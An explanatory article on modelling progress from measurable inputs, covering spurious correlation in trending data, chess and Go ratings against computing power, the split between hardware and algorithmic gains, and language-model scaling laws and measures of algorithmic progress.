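# Modelling AI progress from measurable inputs, and whether the same models work in other fields

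## What it means to model progress from its inputs

Technologies improve at very different speeds, and researchers in many fields have tried to describe the improvement with a formula that relates an outcome measure to one or more inputs. The outcome measure (the dependent variable, in statistics) is what the researcher wants to explain, such as the rating of a chess program, the error of a weather forecast or the price of a solar panel. An input (an independent variable) is a quantity that might explain it, such as computing power, the amount of data, the number of researchers, the number of units already manufactured, or simply the date. In AI the favourite input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because developers can count it and it has changed a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review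 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), puts its growth at roughly four to six times a year for the most advanced models since 2010.

People want these formulas for forecasting and for estimating what would happen if an input changed. A forecast only requires the pattern to continue, but estimating how much AI progress would slow if spending on chips stopped growing also requires that spending to be a cause of progress. A formula with only the date in it may forecast well, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of spending on chips.

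### Three shapes of relation

Most models of progress take one of three shapes, shown here with invented figures. In a relation that is exponential in time, equal stretches of time multiply the outcome by an equal factor. The formula is y = a·e^(bt), where t is time and b sets the speed (a negative b means decline). A cost that halves every two years behaves this way:

| Year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
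|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | $100 | $50 | $25 | $12.50 |

In a semi-log relation, multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the outcome: y = a + b·log₁₀(x). If every tenfold increase in training compute is worth ten points on a test, then b is 10:

| Training compute (operations) | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

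In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor also multiplies the outcome by a fixed factor: y = a·x^(−b) for something that falls, such as a cost or an error. If every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, the exponent b is about 0.32:

| Units made so far | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | $100 | $80 | $64 | $51.20 |

The scaling laws of AI, which predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, are built on power laws.

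These shapes are easy to confuse in historical data, because they turn into one another when the input grows exponentially. If x = x₀·e^(gt), the power law becomes y = a·x₀^(−b)·e^(−bgt), which is exponential in time, and the semi-log formula becomes a straight line in time. So if the factory in the last example doubles its cumulative production every year, its cost falls by 20% a year, and an analyst who has only the dates will find a perfect exponential. Time and cumulative production fit the cost equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which of the two the cost depends on.

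### Several inputs, and how to check a fit

Progress rarely has a single source, so economists often use a production function, which is a formula for calculating output from several inputs. A common form is Q = A·K^α·L^β. For AI research, Q might be the amount of improvement, K the computing power, L the number of researchers and A everything else, including how good the methods are. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If β = 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers while holding computing power fixed multiplies output by about 1.41.

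The exponents are hard to estimate when the inputs grow together. Suppose that computing power and researcher numbers both double every year, and that output grows by 41% a year. Several pairs of exponents fit this record exactly, including α = 0.5 and β = 0, which attributes all the growth to computing power, α = 0 and β = 0.5, which attributes it all to researchers, and 0.25 for each, which divides it equally. If computing power then stopped growing while researcher numbers kept doubling, output growth would stop in the first case, continue at 41% a year in the second, and fall to about 19% in the third. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, which means that the inputs move together too closely for their separate effects to be estimated from the data. Forecasts are unaffected as long as the inputs keep moving together, but even then the model can't show how much each input contributed.

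The usual measure of how well a formula fits is R², the share of the variation in the outcome measure that the fitted formula accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the formula's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average every time. An R² of 0.9 therefore means that the formula's total squared error is a tenth of what guessing the average would produce. R² calculated this way measures fit only on the data the analyst used to choose the formula. A hold-out test is more demanding because the analyst fits the formula on part of the data, preferably the earlier years, and then scores it on the rest.

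### Why two rising series correlate

A high R² is weak evidence of a real relation between an input and progress, because two unconnected quantities that both rise steadily over time will also correlate. Suppose each rises by one unit a year on average, with random scatter (a standard deviation of two units) around its line. Over n years, the steady rise contributes a variance of (n² − 1)/12 to each series and the scatter contributes 4. The correlation between the two series is roughly the first number divided by the sum of both, which is about 0.67 for ten years of data and 0.95 for thirty. In a straight-line fit with a single input, R² is the square of the correlation, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.90 as the record lengthens, even though the quantities are still unconnected.

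The problem can also occur without a steady rise. In a random walk, each value equals the last plus a random step, with no built-in direction. The British statistician Udny Yule found in 1926 that unrelated series of this kind often correlate strongly, which he called "nonsense-correlation". *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) recounts that he rejected any attempt to explain such a correlation by a real link between the two quantities. Granger and Newbold (1974) demonstrated the problem to economists with a simulation. They regressed one random walk on another, unrelated one, and the standard significance test, which should give a false positive 5% of the time, gave one in about three-quarters of the runs.

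These accidental correlations can be large. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Ernst and colleagues that, in the limit of long series, the correlation between two independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49. The average squared correlation, which is the average R² of a straight line fitted to two such walks, is therefore 0.24. For a hundred pairs of truly independent observations, it would be about 0.01.

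Zhu and Xie also show why a longer record doesn't solve the problem. They simulated 2,000 pairs of independent random walks at each of several lengths and computed a distance correlation, a coefficient between zero and one that also picks up curved relations. Its average was 0.51 for walks of 50 steps and 0.50 for walks of 5,000. When they computed the same coefficient from the individual steps, before adding them up, the average fell from 0.24 at 50 steps to 0.025 at 5,000. In a random walk every shock stays in all the later values, so an extra year of data mostly repeats the years before it. A popular safeguard, in which an analyst shuffles the dates of one series many times and counts how often the shuffled data correlate as strongly as the real data, also fails. They prove that for random walks this test ends up declaring a connection almost every time, because shuffling destroys the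 slow drift that produced the correlation. These failures occur because the shocks persist. Where shocks fade, the correlation between two independent series centres on zero in long samples, a standard result that *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1)* (2023) restates.

Data on technologies are especially prone to misleading correlations because the series are often short and almost everything in them rises over time, including computing power, research budgets, the number of researchers and test scores. Correlating yearly changes instead of levels removes much of this shared trend, but with few observations it may leave little except noise. Where possible, an experiment is better. Researchers can train a set of models at sizes they choose while holding the method fixed, so the results don't depend on trends over time.

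Testing the formula on later years held out from the fit also helps, but less than one might hope. In the example of the two rising lines, a formula fitted on the first twenty years will predict the next ten quite well, simply because both lines keep rising. The test is more informative when a boom, a shortage or a funding cut moves the input off its trend, because we can then see whether the outcome follows.

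### Where the question comes from

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, made an early case for modelling AI progress from its inputs. He complained that people who argued about runaway machine intelligence or mass unemployment relied on unstated assumptions about how AI advances, which were too vague to check. Forecasts of other technologies had done better. In his reading of the forecasting literature, quantitative forecasts generally beat qualitative ones, and in AI explicit models beat intuition.

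He proposed writing the drivers down as separate variables, starting with hardware. Faster chips let the same algorithm reach a higher level, since researchers can train larger networks on more data. Better software can spread one job over many machines, and it can also make the same machine finish a task sooner. Finally, faster chips let researchers run more experiments, so they find better algorithms earlier. This last effect complicates dividing the credit between hardware and algorithms, because some of the progress in algorithms comes from better hardware.

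Brundage's proposed model includes human effort in two places. Researchers design the algorithms, and he suggested measuring their work in research years adjusted for quality, or through funding, as studies of clean energy had done. People also tune individual systems by hand, and a score that took months of expert tuning represents less progress than the same score without it. He wanted the model to list sub-fields of AI, such as vision and language, separately, with terms for how much they help or hinder each other within a single system. He also named training data as a possible input. He preferred the plural "states of the art", since the best result on a home computer and the best result on the world's largest cluster are different outcome measures. The paper contains no fitted equation, and he wrote that the right structure and parameters would have to come from data.

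In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists what the field should work on. They used the Delphi technique, in which organisers poll experts in rounds and show them a summary of the answers between rounds. Of the 32 people invited, 15 took part. In the first round, the most common suggestions concerned what the organisers called the "AI production function", which meant analysing the inputs quantitatively and scrutinising the measures of output. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated the resulting questions from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

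One group of questions concerned modelling:

| Question (shortened) | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can we model AI progress? | 3.76 | 3.21 |
| Which methods are best, given the right variables? | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Why is progress faster on some metrics than on others? | 3.40 | 3.56 |
| Can the variables that model AI progress also model progress in other fields? | 3.31 | 3.12 |
| Mean of all questions in the study | 3.83 | 3.35 |

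All four questions scored below the mean for importance, and the question about other fields also scored below the mean for feasibility. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the scores for this group may reflect a "lack of consensus among experts" about the use of models. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence. Only eight people scored the question about other fields. Their importance ratings had a standard deviation of 0.96, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.34, so the gap of 0.52 to the overall mean is around one and a half standard errors. The gap in feasibility is less than one standard error. At least one expert had also proposed each question on the list as a priority, and the organisers warned against taking a low score to mean that a question is unimportant.

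The same experts rated the methods that such models use more highly. Extrapolation scored 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility, and statistical modelling scored 3.9 on both, all above the averages for methods. Extrapolation had already worked in computer chess, where a 1995 textbook extended the trend in program ratings and correctly predicted that a program would defeat the human champion in 1997. The respondents may have preferred extrapolating trends to theorising about their causes, but twelve respondents are too few to tell.

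They gave their highest importance rating, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the field still lacked forecasts with known outcomes to learn from, and that nobody had systematically replicated the best-known models that use trends in computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

### Three kinds of transfer

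The experts thought the question about other fields combines three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the same input matters. For instance, computing power might drive progress in both language models and weather forecasts, even if the two respond to it quite differently. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the outcome changes with the input when other things stay fixed, not just that both have risen.

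A stronger claim is that progress follows the same type of curve in both fields, such as a power law. Brundage saw some reason for optimism, since a simple exponential trend often fits progress surprisingly well across a wide range of technologies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no evidence that this success carried over to AI. The type of curve is also hard to establish without data covering a very wide range of inputs. If an error falls from 100 to 79.4 when compute grows tenfold, both a power law and a semi-log line can fit those two points. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the power law gives 89.1 and the semi-log line gives 89.7, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. After a millionfold increase in compute, the power law gives 25, while the semi-log line gives minus 23, which is impossible for an error.

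The strongest claim is that the coefficients also apply in other fields, so that a number estimated in one field can be used to forecast another. This can't hold for the slope of a semi-log relation, which is in the units of the outcome, such as rating points per tenfold increase in compute. There is no way to convert chess rating points into degrees of forecast error. The exponent of a power law has no units, and a rate of change per year has only units of time, so these can be compared across fields. An exponent of 0.32 means a 20% reduction per doubling of the input, whether the outcome is a price or an error rate. Whether two fields share such a number has to be measured, and small differences matter. Halving the outcome takes a little under a ninefold increase in the input with an exponent of 0.32, but about a thousandfold increase with an exponent of 0.1.

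## Computer chess and Go: playing strength against computing power

Chess offers an unusually long record for testing whether computing power drives progress, because programs have played it since the 1950s and their results translate into a common scale. The outcome measure is the Elo rating, which rises when a player scores better than expected and falls when the player scores worse. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half:

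| Rating lead (points) | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 665 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% | 98% |

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

### How search turns computing power into rating points

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, and estimates who is winning in each position it reaches. If every extra level of search (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by b, looking d levels ahead requires searching about b^d positions. Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of computing power. If each level also adds a fixed number of rating points, the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power (a semi-log relation).

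Early experiments gave rough estimates for both steps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate by Levy and Newborn that a program must run six times faster to search one level deeper. It also describes how Ken Thompson played versions of the chess machine Belle against each other in the 1970s to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. A tenfold increase in speed allows 1/log₁₀(6), or about 1.29, extra levels, so it should add about 257 points in that range. Above 2,000 the gain per level shrank, and Newborn saw a similar decline when he tested deeper searches.

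Programmers can also search deeper on the same machine by pruning, or skipping moves that are unlikely to matter. A participant in *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, estimated that b is 40 with no pruning, 6 with the standard technique (alpha-beta), 4 for programs of the early 1990s and 2 for programs at the time of the discussion. For a search of 20 levels, going from 4 to 2 cuts the work by a factor of about a million. Another participant objected that programs that prune more play worse at the same depth, so the real gain is smaller. Pruning still increases the depth gained from extra computing power. A tenfold increase in power adds 1.3 levels when b is 6 and 3.3 when b is 2.

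### The 1995 extrapolation

In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1997. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, they extended a plot of the best programs' ratings since 1965, so time was the only input. The forecast came true when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov.

The forecast worked because progress had been steady. Grace cites a 1994 calculation by L. Stephen Coles that the best programs had gained about 40 rating points a year since 1960. At that rate, a 100-point error in the rating of either the program or the champion would shift the predicted date by two and a half years, so getting the exact year right took some luck.

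The date when computers overtook the best human also depended on which machines counted. Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chess chips, and winning one match didn't prove that it had the higher rating. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological trends, used the list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs on ordinary computers. The best program on that list didn't overtake the best human until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 and Kasparov stood at 2,851, so 1997 was nine years too early for ordinary computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds regular progress on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal improvement.

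### A production function with computing power in it

A trend in time can't show what would have happened with slower computers. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to estimate this for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Economists usually measure computing by the money spent on it, but a dollar buys more computing every year. Neil Thompson and his co-authors counted the computing itself and gave it a separate place in the production function:

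Y = A·L^α·K^β·IT^γ

Here Y is performance, L labour, K capital other than computers, IT computing power and A, as before, everything else. They argued that labour and other capital had changed very little compared with computing power. Staff numbers at the US weather agency NOAA, for example, fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. They therefore left L and K out of the estimates, so computing power was the only input and the effect of better algorithms was included in the unexplained remainder.

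The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019, with positions examined per second as the input. Ratings up to 2006 came from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. The Go data start in 1990, because earlier records were too sparse, and use arithmetic operations per second as the input. Go ratings are based on the opponent's rank and the handicap. Both inputs are speeds. Neither includes the total computation used to train a neural network, which is the training compute that AI researchers usually count.

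| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical error of the fit (Elo points) | 180 | 396 |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |

The chess formula is rating = 1,078 + 242·log₁₀(positions per second). Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, which gives a rating of 3,087. Since it only narrowly beat a champion rated around 2,850, this estimate seems to be a couple of hundred points too high, which is roughly the formula's typical error. The Deep Blue team had planned on a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, compared with 242 in the formula.

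Computing power for chess grew 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale (log₁₀ 1.38 = 0.14). At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, chess programs should have gained about 34 points a year, and they actually gained 37.6. The same calculation for Go gives 71 points a year. The observed gain was 84, but that average starts in the 1970s, before the computing data begin.

A regression of chess ratings on computing power alone cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of algorithms that improved over the same years. This is the collinearity problem with one of the inputs missing. The estimate that computing power produced 90% of the progress in chess would therefore come out much the same if algorithms had produced half of it. Thompson and colleagues make a similar claim when they interpret the R² of 0.88 as meaning that other causes, such as better algorithms,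 explain only 12%. Suppose that better algorithms added 18.8 points a year and that each tenfold increase in computing power added 134. Computing power grew by 0.14 of a tenfold increase a year, so it would have added another 18.8 points a year. A regression on computing power alone would attribute all 37.6 points to it and give a slope of about 269 instead of 134.

Grace had noticed the same difficulty in an older argument by Levy and Newborn, who pointed out that from 1978 to 1989 each extra level of search that faster hardware allowed had coincided with a 200-point rise in the best ratings. She noted that hardware alone could explain that rise only if software had made roughly no progress for eleven years, which she found implausible.

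### A straight line or a power law?

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce linear gains, which is a semi-log relation. Their production function is a power law, however, so they also fitted the logarithm of the rating to the logarithm of computing power. The exponent was 0.05 for both games, so a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the rating by about 1.12. Compared with the semi-log fit, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.80 in chess and rose from 0.49 to 0.63 in Go.

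The R² values aren't directly comparable, because one model predicts ratings and the other predicts their logarithms, so they don't show that chess follows one curve and Go the other. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as large as the one from 2,000 to 4,000, so the second model gives more weight to errors on weak programs. A fair test would convert the second model's predictions back into Elo points and compare both models' errors on the same programs, preferably later ones that weren't used in the fit.

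The published figures allow a rough version of this test, without the later programs. The power law's typical error is 0.06 in both games, or about 15%, which is around 370 points at a rating of 2,500. This is about twice the semi-log error of 180 points in chess, and slightly less than the semi-log error of 396 in Go. The power law therefore does clearly worse than the semi-log model in chess and about equally well in Go, where it had looked much better by R².

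A more basic objection is that Elo has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent, even though the players would be no stronger. The 0.05 therefore can't be compared with exponents for costs or error rates, which do have a zero. The power law also implies that a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 240 points at a rating of 2,000 and about 430 at 3,500. In experiments with a fixed program, however, the gains shrink as the program gets stronger.

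### Did computing power cause the gains?

Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments and spending decisions rather than on the regressions. Engineers in all five fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. NOAA, for instance, lets a forecast run longer than its normal time limit to see what a faster machine would achieve, and uses the results to help justify funding the machine. Thompson and colleagues also argue that the owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. If the extra power had been useless, the owners could have bought newer hardware at the same or lower cost.

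These are good reasons to believe that computing power helps, and the chess experiments with Belle support them. But they don't show how much of the historical gain came from computing power, because an owner will pay for a faster machine whether it supplies nine-tenths of the improvement or a third. The spending argument is also weaker for chess after 1997. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that spending on chess machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, yet in Grace's data the best programs on the Swedish list gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Rybka's 2006 rating, achieved on an ordinary computer, is hard to explain without better software.

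The paper also repeats the analysis with changes from one observation to the next instead of levels, to guard against a shared trend. In Go the slope fell only slightly, from 246 to 209 points, with an R² of 0.24. In chess it fell from 242 to 93, with an R² of 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to 200. The paper calls this a demanding test, since programmers may need time to exploit new hardware. The chess result doesn't rule out a large effect, but it offers little support for the estimate of 242.

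The history of Go shows why the effects of better algorithms and more computing power are hard to separate. Programs improved sharply after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that evaluates a move by playing out many games from the resulting position. In 2008 the developers of the program MoGo combined this method with supercomputers, so the algorithm and the computing power improved together. Both also improved together in AlphaGo, which used neural networks and a very large machine to beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. In chess, Grace found that the Swedish association had introduced faster computers and a much stronger version of Rybka at the same time, so the 2008 jump on its list also has two explanations.

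### Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

The best way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to change one and hold the other fixed. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered prizes for such experiments. He chose chess because it has a long history and a clear measure of performance, though he accepted that it isn't the most relevant field for future AI.

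A year earlier, *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) had tested a modern chess program at the speeds of older computers. Hippke played Stockfish 8 against slower copies of itself and against older programs, then matched each speed to the computers of past years. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a 1994 desktop computer, three years before Deep Blue reached it on a supercomputer. Hippke estimated that modern algorithms were worth two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress. He kept the memory constant, which may overstate the program's strength on old hardware, because a real 1994 machine had much less memory.

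His figures also show how computing power affects a single program. Stockfish 8 lost about 550 points when he cut its speed by a factor of roughly 1,500, or about 170 points for each factor of ten. This estimate is rough because it depends on converting old benchmarks into a common unit of speed, but it is well below the historical slope of 242 points.

The reverse experiment, running an old program on a new machine, proved harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) played Rebel 6, a descendant of one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, against Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could not measure how much worse Rebel was. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Eight years of better methods therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of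 32, meaning that computing power would have to grow 32-fold to produce the same benefit. Over the same years, the speed of a good desktop processor running Stockfish grew about eightfold, and giving the old version this extra speed closed 189 points of the gap.

Hippke concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress. He divided the 189 points gained from hardware by two estimates of the gap between the versions: 631 points when Stockfish's developers play versions against each other, and 379 on an independent list that includes many programs. But both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they contain only the improvement in software. Total progress should also include the hardware gain. Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points, or about a third, with the smaller gap, and less than a quarter with the larger one. Hardware provided three doublings (a factor of 8) and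 software the equivalent of five (a factor of 32), which gives hardware a similar share. All of this comes from one program in fast games of 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result.

Other chess measurements collected by Grace also point to a smaller hardware effect than the historical slope, which is 73 points per doubling of computing power on the fit by Thompson and colleagues. Doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points in a comparison of Rybka versions, and the usual rule of thumb on chess forums was 60 points for a processor twice as fast. Rybka gained about 200 points on equal hardware between its 2006 version and version 4.1. Grace judged that hardware had produced roughly half of the progress in chess, though she called the estimates very noisy.

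In Go, by contrast, Grace reports tests in which doubling the computation added more than the 74 points in the historical fit. The gain was around 100 points in the middle of the range, although it diminished as the programs got stronger. A likely reason for the larger gain is that the tested programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which can turn almost any amount of extra computing into more simulated games, while many of the older programs in the historical data could not.

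Neural networks make the division between hardware and software even less clear. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor, and that some networks wouldn't run on old machines at all. In *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion from November 2025, Blass quotes another member who asked whether using graphics processors should count as a software or a hardware jump, since neural networks would have achieved far less without them. There may be no correct answer, because neither the method nor the hardware would have produced the gain alone.

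By 2026 the best chess programs had been stronger than any human for about two decades. In July 2021 Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,547, 665 points above the human record, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. If ratings from computer and human events are comparable, the Elo formula predicts that it would score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. Developers can learn very little about further progress from such one-sided games, so they have to rate programs against each other. The measured size of an improvement then depends on the opponents, as the two estimates for Stockfish show.

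### Hardware and algorithms in other computing problems

Grace examined five other areas to see whether chess and Go were typical. Across the six, she estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, but the records vary a lot. Solvers for one class of logic puzzle (Boolean satisfiability) improved by only 5–15% a year in competitions, while some programs for mixed integer optimisation (planning problems with whole-number choices) roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. She couldn't separate the gains from algorithms and hardware for factoring large numbers. AI Impacts cautions that her findings stop in 2013 and that progress in machine learning appeared to speed up afterwards.

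Another problem, which Grace acknowledged, is selection, because people write about algorithms that have improved dramatically. Hanson (2013) quotes several such cases in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*. One optimisation problem became 43 million times faster to solve, with a factor of about 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. For sparse systems of linear equations, hardware contributed four orders of magnitude of improvement over 25 years and software contributed six. For simulations of many bodies attracting each other, hardware contributed seven orders of magnitude over 30 years and software contributed ten. Algorithms supplied about 60% of the orders of magnitude in all three cases, but researchers had picked out these problems because they improved so much.

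Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this bias by starting from textbooks. They identified 113 families of exact algorithms that at least one of 57 textbooks described as important, and traced their improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. A family is a set of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They left out chess because nobody can verify that a chess program has found the best answer. They counted an improvement only if it made the number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem, and compared the resulting gains with a standard benchmark of processor speed.

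The variation was enormous. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone had replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. Progress also came in rare, large steps, with an average of 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm. The comparison with hardware depends heavily on problem size:

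| Size of the problem (items) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The speedup from a better algorithm can grow with the size of the problem. If an old method takes n steps and a new one takes log₂ n, the new method is twice as fast for four items (2 steps instead of 4), four times as fast for sixteen (4 instead of 16), and more than 30 million times as fast for a billion. These step counts ignore constant factors, which can make a theoretically better algorithm useless in practice, as has happened with some methods for multiplying matrices. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants for the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct them and found that they made almost no difference.

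Faster computers are also one reason people attempt larger problems, so hardware progress increases the measured contribution of algorithms. A split between hardware and algorithms estimated at one scale of computing may therefore be wrong at another, even for the same problem and the same two algorithms.

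## Language models: prediction error against compute, data and time

Unlike the chess records, the scaling laws for language models come from controlled experiments. They predict error well as long as the training method stays the same. Progress from one year to the next is much harder to explain because the methods change too.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The outcome measure is the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training loss is the average over the training text, and the test loss is the same average over text that the model hasn't seen. Some researchers report the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

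| Probability given to the actual next token | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The loss can't reach zero, because even a perfect model couldn't always predict how a writer will continue.

### How the scaling law works

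The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. Both terms are power laws.

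As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so total training compute is C ≈ 6ND. About two of those operations process the token, and about four calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list the 2022 constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to a small model and to three ways of spending a hundred times as much compute:

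| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2×10²⁰ | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 |
| 10× both | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2×10²² | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.13 |
| 100× parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2×10²² | 0.074 | 0.536 | 2.30 |
| 100× tokens | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2×10²² | 0.354 | 0.148 | 2.19 |

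Increasing both model size and data gives the lowest loss. If a developer divides compute optimally between the two, the reducible loss (L − E) is a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.154. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes about ninety times as much compute.

Researchers have since revised these constants. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data in 2024 and estimated E at 1.8. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives the experimental estimate of β as about 0.37. Gundlach and colleagues collected other estimates of E, which range from 1.68 to 2.01, and use 1.9 themselves. Some of the variation in E reflects real differences in how hard kinds of text are to predict, but the reanalysis changed E by 0.11 using the same data. That change is a quarter of the reducible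 loss in the second row of the table, so the formula becomes unreliable as a model's loss approaches E.

### The 2020 and 2022 laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In their formula, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With 100 times as much compute, the formula therefore recommends a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text.

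Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and data should grow about equally. Their result became known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it. Later papers traced the error in the 2020 law to Kaplan and colleagues' small experiments, their parameter counts (which left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary) and their fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

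With 1.2×10²² operations, the 2020 rule recommends about 47 billion parameters and 42 billion tokens. If the 2022 law is correct, this gives a loss of 2.22, and a developer who followed the 2022 rule could reach the same loss with three to four times less compute. The saving grows with compute, reaching about sevenfold at 10²³ operations according to the formula given by Gundlach and colleagues. This was an algorithmic improvement, although it changed nothing inside the model.

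### Adding time to the formula

A scaling law describes one method at one time. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers first compared how much compute old and new methods needed to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained 15 well-known image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months.

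The measured improvement from a new method depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. An old method can reach a low level with a little more compute, which makes the new method seem only slightly better, but it may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a high level, or never reach it. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, found that this choice could change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of about ten. They instead fitted one statistical model, based on scaling laws, to about a hundred image-recognition systems. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

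Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same method to text. They started from the 2022 scaling law and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year. If Y is the year and Y₀ a reference year, the effective quantities are:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

They then put N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D:

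L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

In this formula, two models of the same size trained on the same amount of data can have different losses if they came out in different years. The fit gives the growth rates a and b, and the doubling times are ln(2)/a for parameters and ln(2)/b for data. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is a + b. If the value of each token doubled every 12 months and the value of each parameter every 24, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

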